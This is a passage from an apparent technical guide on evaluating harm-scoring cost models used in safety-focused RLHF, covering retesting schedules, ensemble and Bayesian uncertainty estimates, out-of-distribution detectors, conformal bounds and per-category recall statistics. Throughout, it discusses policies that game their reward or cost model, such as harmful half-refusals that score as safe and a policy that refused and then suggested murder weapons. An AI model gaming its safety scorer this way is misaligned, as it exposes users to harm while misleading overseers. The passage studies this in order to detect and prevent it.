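$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. In theory, this weighting gives the right answer with enough data, but in practice the weights soon become extreme, as in importance sampling, because each one is the product of the ratios for every token in both responses. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight.

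To keep training stable, they limited the ratio to 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This capped each comparison's weight at 1.0023 times its normal value, so the correction was very small. Their method still improved the policy. With a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

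But much of the gain seems to come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. None of these comparisons included a reward model retrained with equal weights, so the contribution of the weights is unknown.

Testers who want to reuse old labels in a calibration test face the same problem. If the logarithms of the weights for single responses are normally distributed, and the new policy has a KL divergence of D nats from the old one, the effective number of labels is

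$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-2D}$$

Reweighting 3,000 old labels leaves the equivalent of about 1,100 if the policy has moved by half a nat, 55 at two nats and less than one at five. The policies that Wolf and colleagues trained often moved by 50 nats or more. Reweighting may be adequate for comparing neighbouring checkpoints, but not for comparing the start of training with the end.

Weights also cannot make up for missing examples. If the old policy produced a certain kind of half-refusal once in a million responses, a dataset of 30,000 responses has about a 3% chance of containing one.

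### A retesting schedule

There is no established interval for retesting a cost model. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their scorers every 300 steps in runs of 6,000, and Ackermann and colleagues retrained theirs after every 100,000 samples, but both had automatic labels. When people do the labelling, a reasonable starting point is:

| When | New human labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400, on the lowest-scored of 100 candidates and a random one for each of 200 prompts | Find errors that training could exploit |
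| Every saved checkpoint | None | Track KL divergence, λ, average score, length and refusal style |
| A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, or sooner if KL divergence has doubled since the last labelled check | 500, of which 300 score below −3, 100 score between −1 and +1, and 100 are from the top 1% | Measure the signed error in each band |
| Final policy | At least 3,000, sampled by score band | Repeat the full calibration test |
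| After a change to the cost model or the prompts | 500 as above, plus a rescored set of labelled outputs from earlier rounds | Find new errors and any loss of accuracy on older harms |

The 300 low-scoring responses matter most for detecting selection. If they score about −6 on average and the scores are calibrated, the expected number of harmful responses is below one, and four or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Each response needs several independent labels, because annotators who wrongly mark 2% of harmless responses as harmful would produce about six false positives in the sample.

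Repeated testing also creates false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 95% level, a perfectly calibrated cost model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. After a first failure, testers should therefore draw a second sample of the same size, and relabel only if the model fails again.

The unlabelled measures can show where to look:

- *Score.* The average cost score falls, but the labelled harm rate does not. The policy may be exploiting errors, or harmless outputs may simply be scoring lower than before. Labels from the lowest band can distinguish these.
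- *Length.* Longer responses are not proof of exploitation. In the maths study, the average length rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens with the judge's reward, but it rose almost as much, to 1,049, with the answer key. Testers should compare harm rates in long and short responses with similar scores.
- *Refusal style.* More responses may begin with a refusal or warning and then help anyway, as when Safe RLHF's first-round policy declined to name a murder weapon and then suggested two. Testers should count plain refusals, partial refusals and full answers separately, and label about 100 responses of any type that is growing quickly.

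Formatting mistakes can look like exploitation of the cost model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the training reward rises while held-out quality falls because prompts are formatted differently in training and evaluation. Testers should rule out a formatting mismatch before paying for new labels.

Developers should collect new labels and retrain the cost model if a calibration error appears in two successive samples, or if a style of response that is rare in the training data becomes common. If they confirm even one severe harm among the low-scoring outputs, they should pause training without waiting for a second sample. They should add the new labels to the old ones, keep some of the new prompts for testing, and restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model. The new cost model will have its own scale, so they must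 also set the limit again before training resumes.

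## Testing whether uncertainty estimates flag the errors

People can label only a small share of what a policy writes, so testers want to know which cost scores are most likely to be wrong. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of each score. Developers can use these estimates to raise the cost scores of doubtful outputs during training, and testers can use them to choose which outputs people should check. Both uses require the estimated uncertainty to be high for the outputs that the cost model scores incorrectly.

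### Too little data, or people who disagree

A cost model's prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar outputs. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The prediction can also be uncertain because people disagree about whether an output is harmful. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels can help estimate more precisely but can't reduce.

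An ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task, can help to tell them apart. If model k gives an output a probability p_k of being harmful, and p̄ is the average over K models, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no label. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the second is the disagreement between them. If four models all give an output a 50% chance of harm, the terms are 0.25 and 0, and people would probably disagree about whether the output is harmful. If the models give 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are about 0.05 and 0.20. The models probably need more training data on outputs like that one.

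People often disagree about borderline cases of harm. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had several annotators label 225 prompts from a dataset built around the mistakes of a strong guard model. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Oesterling and colleagues found that language models used as annotators also disagree, with any two giving conflicting labels to 10–20% of *BeaverTails* samples.

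The disagreement between annotators is also systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who applied their judgements less consistently also rated content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. This doesn't show which group was right. But if the inconsistent annotators are too lenient, the average label understates harm, and no estimate of the spread around that average will reveal the error.

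### Ways to estimate uncertainty

The most common method is to train an ensemble of cost models and take the standard deviation of their scores. The models may differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. They may also start from different pretrained models, which takes much more compute but makes their errors more varied.

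Developers can save compute by training several output layers or adapters (small sets of added weights) on one language model instead of training several full models. They can also run a single model several times with random parts switched off, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three output layers protected a policy against overoptimisation about as well as three full reward models. However, output layers on the same language model share any mistakes in how it represents text.

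An approximate Bayesian layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the weights of the last layer as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the spread for an output as

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

where z is the language model's internal representation of the output, a list of numbers. The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ and z⁻ for the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before seeing any data. The spread is large if the output differs from others in ways that the training pairs seldom did.

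When a cost model is trained on rankings alone, anything in the representation that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the layer correctly remains uncertain about the offset that rankings can't determine. Safety labels would add terms for single responses and reduce that uncertainty. However, if the language model represents a new kind of harm almost exactly as it represents a familiar refusal, u will be small and won't flag the error.

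Some models output a mean and a spread directly. The spread mostly reflects noise in the labels, so it is better at predicting disagreement among people than at recognising unfamiliar text. On an output unlike anything in training, the predicted spread is as unreliable as the predicted mean.

Finally, distance and energy scores ignore the question of harm and estimate how far an input lies from the training data.

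### Forming a cautious cost

Developers usually turn an uncertainty estimate into a cautious score. For a reward they subtract a multiple of the spread. For a cost they add it, because a high cost is bad:

$$C_{\text{cautious}} = \bar C + m\,s$$

Here C̄ is the average score of the ensemble, s is the standard deviation of the members' scores and m is a multiple that the developers choose. The table shows two invented harmful outputs, four models and a multiple of 2:

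| Output | Scores from four models | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious cost | Result at a cut-off of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1, −1.8, −2.4, −1.9 | −2.05 | 0.26 | −1.5 | Passes |
| B | −4, 1, −2, 3 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 | Caught |

Both outputs would have passed on their average scores. The cautious cost catches B because the models' scores for it vary widely, but it misses A because the models all underestimate A's cost by similar amounts. Catching A would require multiplying the standard deviation by almost 8, which would also flag a harmless output with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of only 0.8.

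More models would not help with output A. Suppose each model's error is a shared part b plus an independent part with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average over K models is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves b² unchanged, and the spread between models estimates only σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble of reward models with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that suits the biased average.

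Training against a cautious cost can even favour shared errors. In the earlier example, the policy writes harmless responses scored at −6 and, 1% of the time, harmful half-refusals scored at −8. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the harmless responses and 0.2 for the half-refusals, the cautious costs are −5 and −7.6, so the half-refusals still look safer. A developer who keeps the lowest-scored of 100 candidates gets a harmful one 63% of the time, the same as without the correction.

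The spread of scores in an ensemble of reward models can also mislead, because rankings don't determine each prompt's offset. Two models can differ by ten points and still agree on every comparison. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) and *RewardUQ* both add a penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards zero. A cost model's safety labels also tie its scores to zero, but testers should check that the ensemble's members give similar scores to plainly harmless text before interpreting their spread.

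### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, where a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. They used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as a stand-in for human judgement. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

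In one test, the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. All three methods improved true quality by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when 25% of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With wrong labels, the plain mean still led to reward hacking, while the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt quality.

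The wrong labels in this experiment were random. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, and every member of an ensemble can learn those.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 had almost the same accuracy. After a policy had trained against one of them, their scores for the policy's outputs differed much more, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

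For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, they used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A bigger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

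Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed in several ways. Training an assistant for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members scored the changed outputs higher, so the spread of their scores did not flag the errors. The researchers note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where training can push a policy.

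Later work has focused on improving uncertainty estimates and finding new ways to use them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes the estimated variance of the reward in the policy's training objective. *RewardUQ* tests the estimates themselves, comparing ensembles of output layers, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

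No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. In the two models examined closely, the bounds had an average error below one percentage point, but this measure counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed rate. A method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score, so *RewardUQ* also counts predictions that are both confident and wrong. For a cost model, the most serious of these errors would be on harmful outputs like A, whose whole interval lies below zero.

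### Evidence from harm scorers

None of these ensemble studies tests a harmfulness cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* puts a confidence bound on a learned harm cost, but the bound covers sampling error, not errors in the cost model's scores.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, and used that probability to train two policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Jev's confidence is the larger of its probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless". Verdicts with confidence below 93% can go to a stronger judge.

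On a public test set with human labels, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) with at least 93% confidence. It made no confident false alarms. Its expected calibration error was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard, so good average calibration did not prevent confident misses. Raising the cut-off to 99% would reduce these misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then need a second opinion.

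Other scorers often made the same mistakes. At the same referral rate, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 responses and WildGuard missed 16. If Jev's and Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent, the two would have shared about three misses. Although different organisations built the three scorers, they would agree on many of the responses that an ensemble of them missed.

In all 11 runs that trained against Jev's probabilities, confidently passed harm became rarer according to the main reference judge, although the fall was statistically significant in only seven. In one run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But harms that Jev could detect usually declined faster, so a growing share of the remaining harm was harm that confidence would not flag. When the researchers rounded Jev's probabilities to a yes or no before using them as rewards, confidently passed harm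 rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs.

Two annotators then labelled 200 responses from the end of two runs, and ten of the confidently passed responses were judged harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for second opinions, flagged none of these ten, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one. But the annotators never both marked the same one of the ten as harmful, and their overall agreement was low (kappa 0.21). Some of these cases may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harm rather than clear errors that better scorers would fix.

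### Detecting unfamiliar outputs

A detector of unfamiliar outputs could in principle catch errors that all the models share. LeVine and colleagues tested a simple one on the reward model and translated summaries described earlier. Their energy score for a prompt with two responses scored r₀ and r₁ is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\right)$$

High rewards give a low energy, which is interpreted as a sign that the text resembles the training data. Two measures were used to test this. The first, AUROC, is how often an unfamiliar example had a higher energy than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. The second is how many familiar examples a tester would flag in order to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

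| What was translated | AUROC | Familiar examples flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

This is too weak for most uses. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are unfamiliar, a tester who wants to catch 95 of them will also flag about 7,100 of the 9,900 familiar ones.

The method also transfers poorly to cost models. With a single response, the energy is minus its score. If testers treat the cost model as a two-way classifier with raw scores of C for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", the energy is −log(e^C + 1), which still depends only on C. The energy therefore can't separate a familiar refusal with a cost score of −6 from a strange harmful answer with the same score.

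Separating those two outputs requires something besides the score, such as the model's internal representation. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure distances between representations of prompts. For each known type of attack they compute an average representation μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the representations vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt with representation z is

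$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The method counts a difference as large if it is unusual for that type of attack, which it judges by comparing the distance with those of held-out prompts of the same type. It then combines the results over a stream of prompts and raises an alarm only if no known type explains the stream. A version that uses only the latest prompts detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and one that uses the whole history detected 64.8%.

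These detectors need a run of similar prompts, so they would miss a single rare output. Testers could adapt them to detect when a new checkpoint's outputs differ from those of earlier checkpoints, but such a difference is not evidence of harm. The adapted detectors would flag a policy that had learned to answer in verse and miss a harmful answer that closely resembles a refusal.

### An acceptance test

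Testers should run the acceptance test on attack families that were not used to develop the cost model or the uncertainty method, or to choose the multiple. The test has three parts.

**1. Does uncertainty predict error?** The evaluator labels a sample of the outputs that the cost model passes, then calculates the AUROC for uncertainty, which is the chance that a missed harm has higher uncertainty than a correctly passed output. The sample includes only passed outputs because an estimate that flags only false alarms could otherwise look good overall. With 50 missed harms and 500 correct passes, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

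Testers should report results separately for each attack family and compare them with a baseline that needs no extra computation, the cost score itself. Scores just below zero are the least certain under the sigmoid, so an ensemble that flags errors no better than closeness to zero does not justify its extra computation.

**2. Measure the missed harm that remains after referral.** Send the most uncertain passed outputs to people and count the harmful ones left over. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, the cost model misses 40 of them, and people can check 500 of the outputs it passes:

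| How testers choose the 500 | Missed harms found | Missed harm remaining, as a share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 38% |
| Cost score closest to zero | 16 | 24% |
| Largest spread between models | 18 | 22% |
| Highest cautious cost | 24 | 16% |

The spread alone finds far more harms than random choice but only two more than the plain score. Combining the score and the spread works better here. The table assumes that people recognise every harm they are shown, so a real test should also account for the harms they overlook.

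In published results, referring uncertain outputs to people reduced errors much more for some models than for others. Hu measured the error rate left on a balanced set of harmful and harmless items after people took over the half on which each model was least confident. It fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, despite that model's low ECE. Temperature scaling could not have helped, because it does not change how the outputs rank by confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a fall from 17.2% to 5.5% for its own guard model.

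Few developers could have people review half of all outputs, but a small review budget may not be enough for some scorers. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. With an allowed error rate of 10%, only about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts could go unreviewed. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) also learns when to refer a decision to human reviewers, using a model's word probabilities and indicators of why it is uncertain. The reason matters because extra reviewers can correct errors caused by a model's lack of knowledge, but if people disagree about the right verdict, adding reviewers may only reproduce that disagreement.

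All of these results combine missed harms with false alarms. When harm is rare, most errors may be false alarms, so the overall error rate can fall sharply while nearly every missed harm remains.

**3. Testers can check whether intervals or label sets are correct as often as stated.** They can group outputs with similar intervals, such as "2% to 6% chance of harm", and check whether the group's observed harm rate falls in that range. They need a group because a single label can't test an interval. If the method instead gives each output a set of possible labels ("harmless", "harmful" or both), sets with a stated rate of 95% should contain the human label at least 95% of the time.

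They should calculate this rate on harmful outputs alone, because otherwise a method that labels every output "harmless" would pass when harm is rare. A method with a true rate of 95% would fail on 11 or more of 100 harmful outputs from a new attack family only about 1% of the time, so that many failures would be strong evidence against a stated rate of 95%.

The cautious cost fails a simple version of this check that doesn't involve actual harm. A bound two standard deviations above the mean should cover about 98% of a normal distribution. But with only four models, the mean and standard deviation are themselves uncertain, so the bound covers the score of a fifth model from the same process only about 91% of the time. Checking whether it covers the true level of harm requires labels.

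Conformal prediction sets such bounds without assuming any particular distribution. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses it to stop conversations before an attack succeeds. To apply it to a cost model, we would take n labelled harmful outputs and set the cut-off so that at least 0.95 × (n + 1) of them are flagged. With 199 harmful outputs, at least 190 must be flagged, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. A new harmful output then has at least a 95% chance of being flagged.

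The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because a poor score only leads to more false alarms. It requires the new output to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same source and their order carries no information. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers can achieve this by choosing attackers at random from a fixed pool. Training a policy against the cost model breaks this condition, because it favours harmful outputs with low scores. A new attack family can also break it.

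Developers who train on a cautious cost should therefore repeat the earlier check for selection errors, labelling the candidate with the lowest cautious cost for each prompt. If these candidates are harmful more often than randomly chosen ones, the models share errors that training is likely to find.

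## Comparing accuracy across low-frequency harm categories

A cost model can catch most harmful outputs and still miss an entire category of harm. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmful outputs are hate speech and 20 are instructions for making weapons. A model that catches 90% of the hate speech and none of the weapons instructions still has an overall recall of 88%.

Calibration measured across all outputs can hide errors in a rare category. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a cost score of −1.4, which implies a 20% chance of harm. Of these, 900 are insults, 16% of which are harmful, and 100 are about weapons, 56% of which are harmful. In total, 200 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, so the model looks calibrated at that score, but it understates the risk of the weapons outputs by 36 percentage points.

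### How uneven the training data are

The 14 harm categories in *BeaverTails* differ greatly in size. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists how many labels the larger release has for each. These are some of them:

| Label | Training set | Test set | Training labels per child abuse label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 134,185 | 14,707 | 81 |
| Discrimination | 24,006 | 2,772 | 14 |
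| Controversial topics | 9,233 | 981 | 5.5 |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 440 | 2.1 |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 176 | 1 |

There are even fewer distinct examples than labels, because each question-and-answer pair received 3.34 labels on average. The 1,664 child abuse labels may come from about 500 different answers, and the 176 in the test set from about 50. Ji and colleagues list child abuse and animal abuse as underrepresented.

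In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset from the same group, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to even out the categories by having language models write most of the prompts, separately for each of 19 categories. The dataset has 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, but the researchers still plan to add data for underrepresented categories. Severity is also uneven, with 13.5% of the harmful pairs graded minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe.

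### Why accuracy differs between categories

*The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), a study of image classifiers, found that error more than doubled each time the number of training images fell by a factor of ten. By that rule, the error rate on *BeaverTails* would be more than twice as high for child abuse as for discrimination, which has far more examples. The rule may not apply to language models, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about most kinds of harm, while the image classifiers learned almost nothing about one class from examples of another. Rare classes can still be difficult for text classifiers. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models that classify reports of terrorist attacks and found that performance differed most on the three rarest types, which made up 1.7% of cases.

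The severity grades in *PKU-SafeRLHF* show a similar pattern. A moderation model trained on them correctly identified 85% of moderate cases, but only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones. Scarcity may not be the only reason, since moderate is the middle grade and a model may default to it when a case is unclear. A severe case that the model graded as moderate would still count as harmful.

Subtle harms such as manipulation may lack the kind of words that a scorer can recognise in threats and slurs. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested guard models on risks to young people. Existing models did relatively well on physical aggression and impersonation, where the language is often explicit, but missed far more in some other categories. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that AI assistants that process images and sound understood sexual and psychological harms less well than physical, financial or privacy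 harms. This evidence is indirect because those assistants were not harm scorers.

Annotators may agree that a response is harmful but disagree about its category. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and Ji, Hong and colleagues report that annotators labelled some pairs inconsistently. Their moderation model matched the full set of category labels on 71.3% of examples.

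Label errors distort measured accuracy most in rare categories. Suppose 20 of 10,000 outputs are weapons instructions, and annotators label all 20 correctly but also mislabel 0.2% of the other outputs as weapons instructions. The category then appears to have 40 cases, half of them wrong. A cost model that catches 18 of the real cases and flags one of the mislabeled ones has a measured recall of 48%, although its true recall is 90%. Testers should have a second person check every label in a rare category before they conclude that the cost model is weak there.

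### Published results by category

No developer of a released cost model appears to have published its accuracy by harm category. The figures for Safe RLHF and *BeaverTails* cover all categories together. Ji, Hong and colleagues report precision and recall for each of their 19 categories, but only for the moderation model. They compared their cost model's scores with people's safety grades and found that a score of zero falls between the grades for unsafe and safe responses. They describe the scores as well calibrated, but the comparison combines all categories and shows the average score for each grade rather than the share of responses at each score that are harmful.

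Calibration results for guard models have the same gap. Liu and colleagues measured calibration only for the choice between safe and unsafe, because guard models and datasets categorize harm too differently to compare. The available results by category therefore show how much harm a scorer catches.

The most detailed come from Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard* (ICG), which describes a classifier that gives a separate score for each of 14 categories. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe responses, then counted the harmful responses it caught:

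| Category | Harmful responses | Caught by ICG | Caught by the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 75 | 75 (100%) | 59 (78.7%) |
| Sexual content | 52 | 51 (98.1%) | 50 (96.2%) |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 79 | 75 (94.9%) | 34 (43.0%) |
| Self-harm | 74 | 69 (93.2%) | 38 (51.4%) |
| Biological weapons | 97 | 85 (87.6%) | 52 (53.6%) |
| Violence | 58 | 50 (86.2%) | 42 (72.4%) |
| All 14 categories | 1,040 | 969 (93.2%) | 690 (66.3%) |

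The last column shows the best result from any other model, chosen separately for each row. Every other model therefore missed at least half of the child safety responses, although one detected almost all of the sexual content.

The pattern was different for user requests. ICG caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of the 157 about chemical weapons, and no other model caught more than 65.6% of those. ICG caught 91.7% of the responses about chemical weapons. A harm category may be much easier to recognise in answers, which are what a cost model scores, than in requests.

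*SalamahBench* (2026) tested three guard models on responses from Arabic language models. Of 60 harmful responses about suicide and self-harm, Qwen3Guard caught 91.7%, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.3% and PolyGuard caught 5.0%. A majority vote of the three caught 26.7%, because the two weak models outvoted the strong one. Llama Guard 4 also missed most harmful responses about sex-related crimes, which its accuracy did not show. It caught only 12.1% of them, but its accuracy in that category was 73.3%, close to the 72.5% a model would get by calling every response safe.

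These two studies seem to disagree about Qwen3Guard, which caught at most 51.4% of the self-harm responses in the tests by Ovalle and colleagues. The studies used different languages, definitions of harm and thresholds, so how weak a model appears in one category depends partly on the test.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve (a perfect score is 1) for an older moderation model on 13 categories. All seven subcategories, most of which cover more serious harms, score below their parent categories. For example, harassment scores 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637, while self-harm scores 0.841 and instructions for self-harm 0.673.

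Part of this difference may come from rarity alone, because rarer harm lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. OpenAI gives no case counts, so readers can't tell how much of the difference reflects worse detection.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit of safety judges, also found that accuracy varied across six HarmBench categories: chemical and biological harm, cybercrime, harassment and bullying, misinformation, illegal acts, and a general group of other harms. The audit presents these results in a chart, without giving the numbers in the text or analysing how certain the differences are. It suggests that safety evaluations may favour categories that are easy to judge and overlook subtler harms.

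This is plausible, but the audit is weak evidence for it. Its 100 requests average fewer than 17 per category, and accuracy varied widely between requests, so a few difficult ones could make a whole category look hard. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, so agreement between judges would not reveal a weak category either.

### How many cases a comparison needs

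Suppose a cost model catches 90% of harmful outputs in a common category and 12 of 15 in a rare one. Its recall on the rare category is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. If the true recall there were also 90%, the model would still catch 12 or fewer of the 15 about 18% of the time, so the tester cannot tell from this result whether the model does worse on the rare category.

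With 15 cases, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a real fall from 90% to 80% only about 16% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the test's power, and 80% is a common target. If p₀ is the recall in the common category and p₁ the recall in the rare one, the number of harmful cases needed for 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

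For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 86. The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True recall in the rare category | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 316 |
| 80% | 86 |
| 70% | 24 |

These numbers assume that the cases are independent, so 86 answers to the same prompt are not enough. They also assume that the tester already knows the 90% precisely. If the tester instead estimates both accuracies from samples of the same size, each category needs 199 cases to detect a ten-point gap. The *BeaverTails* test set has only about 50 different child abuse answers, too few to detect such a gap reliably.

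### A procedure for comparing categories

1. *Fix the categories before looking at any scores.* A tester who chooses them afterwards can merge a weak category with a strong one, or split categories until one looks bad by chance. The list also needs an "other" category, since any fixed list has gaps. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety frameworks and found none that covers a child mentioning possible abuse to a chatbot.

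2. *Oversample rare categories.* Testers can send the policy extra prompts on a rare topic, then weight the results by how often each topic occurs in use, as they do with score bands. Some weapons instructions will come from ordinary chemistry questions, so part of the sample must come from other topics.

3. *Report both averages.* A micro average weights each category by how common its harm is, while a macro average counts every category equally. In this invented example, the tester has labelled at least 100 harmful outputs in each of three categories:

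| Category | Harmful outputs per million | Caught in the test | Recall | Missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 800 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 80 |
| Fraud | 180 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 18 |
| Weapons instructions | 20 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 8 |

The micro average is 89.4% and the macro average is 80%. The unweighted total is 330 of 400, or 82.5%, which describes only the tester's sample. A macro average can hide one weak category among 14, so the report should list every category with its count and interval.

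4. *Correct for the number of comparisons.* As in retesting, false differences add up, and 14 independent tests of equally good categories at the 5% level have a 51% chance of finding at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 147 cases instead of 86.

ICG caught all 75 responses about fraud but only 50 of 58 about violence, a difference that is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If its recall were equal in both categories, a split this extreme would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. But these are the best and worst of 14 categories, which form 91 possible pairs, so the corrected significance threshold is about 1 in 1,800. ICG's weakness on requests about chemical weapons, tested against its other categories, remains clearly significant after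 correction.

A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real gaps in accuracy harder to detect, which is a problem for the gravest harms. For those harms, testers can treat a difference that is significant before correction as a reason to collect more cases.

5. *Use partial pooling for the smallest categories.* Partial pooling moves each category's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the category has fewer cases. If the cost model catches x of n harmful outputs in a category, and average recall is μ, the pooled estimate is

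$$\hat r = \frac{x + k\mu}{n + k}$$

The constant k is the number of cases the average counts for. Statistical software usually estimates it from how much the categories differ. With μ at 90% and k at 20, the estimated accuracy for the category with 12 of 15 correct rises from 80% to 86%. If the categories are similar, such estimates will usually be closer to the truth than the raw figures.

Pooling can also hide a real outlier. If the model catches only 6 of 15 harmful outputs in one category, the raw recall is 40%, but the pooled estimate is 69%. If recall in the other categories is all close to 90%, the software may estimate very little variation between categories and set k at 100, which raises the pooled estimate to 83%. Yet a category with a true recall of 90% would produce 6 or fewer catches only about three times in a million.

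Testers should report raw and pooled figures side by side. For each category, they should also estimate the average from the other categories and check whether the category's raw result is plausible given those others. If it isn't, they should report only the raw figure for that category.

### When the rarest category matters most

In the three-category example, the cost model misses 98 cases of hate speech and fraud per million outputs but only 8 sets of weapons instructions. If a missed set of instructions does more than about 12 times as much damage as a missed case of hate speech or fraud, the rarest category accounts for most of the damage. At 100 times, it accounts for 89%. At that ratio, raising recall on weapons from 60% to 90% would prevent far more damage than catching every case of hate speech and fraud, although it would raise the micro average by only 0.6 points.

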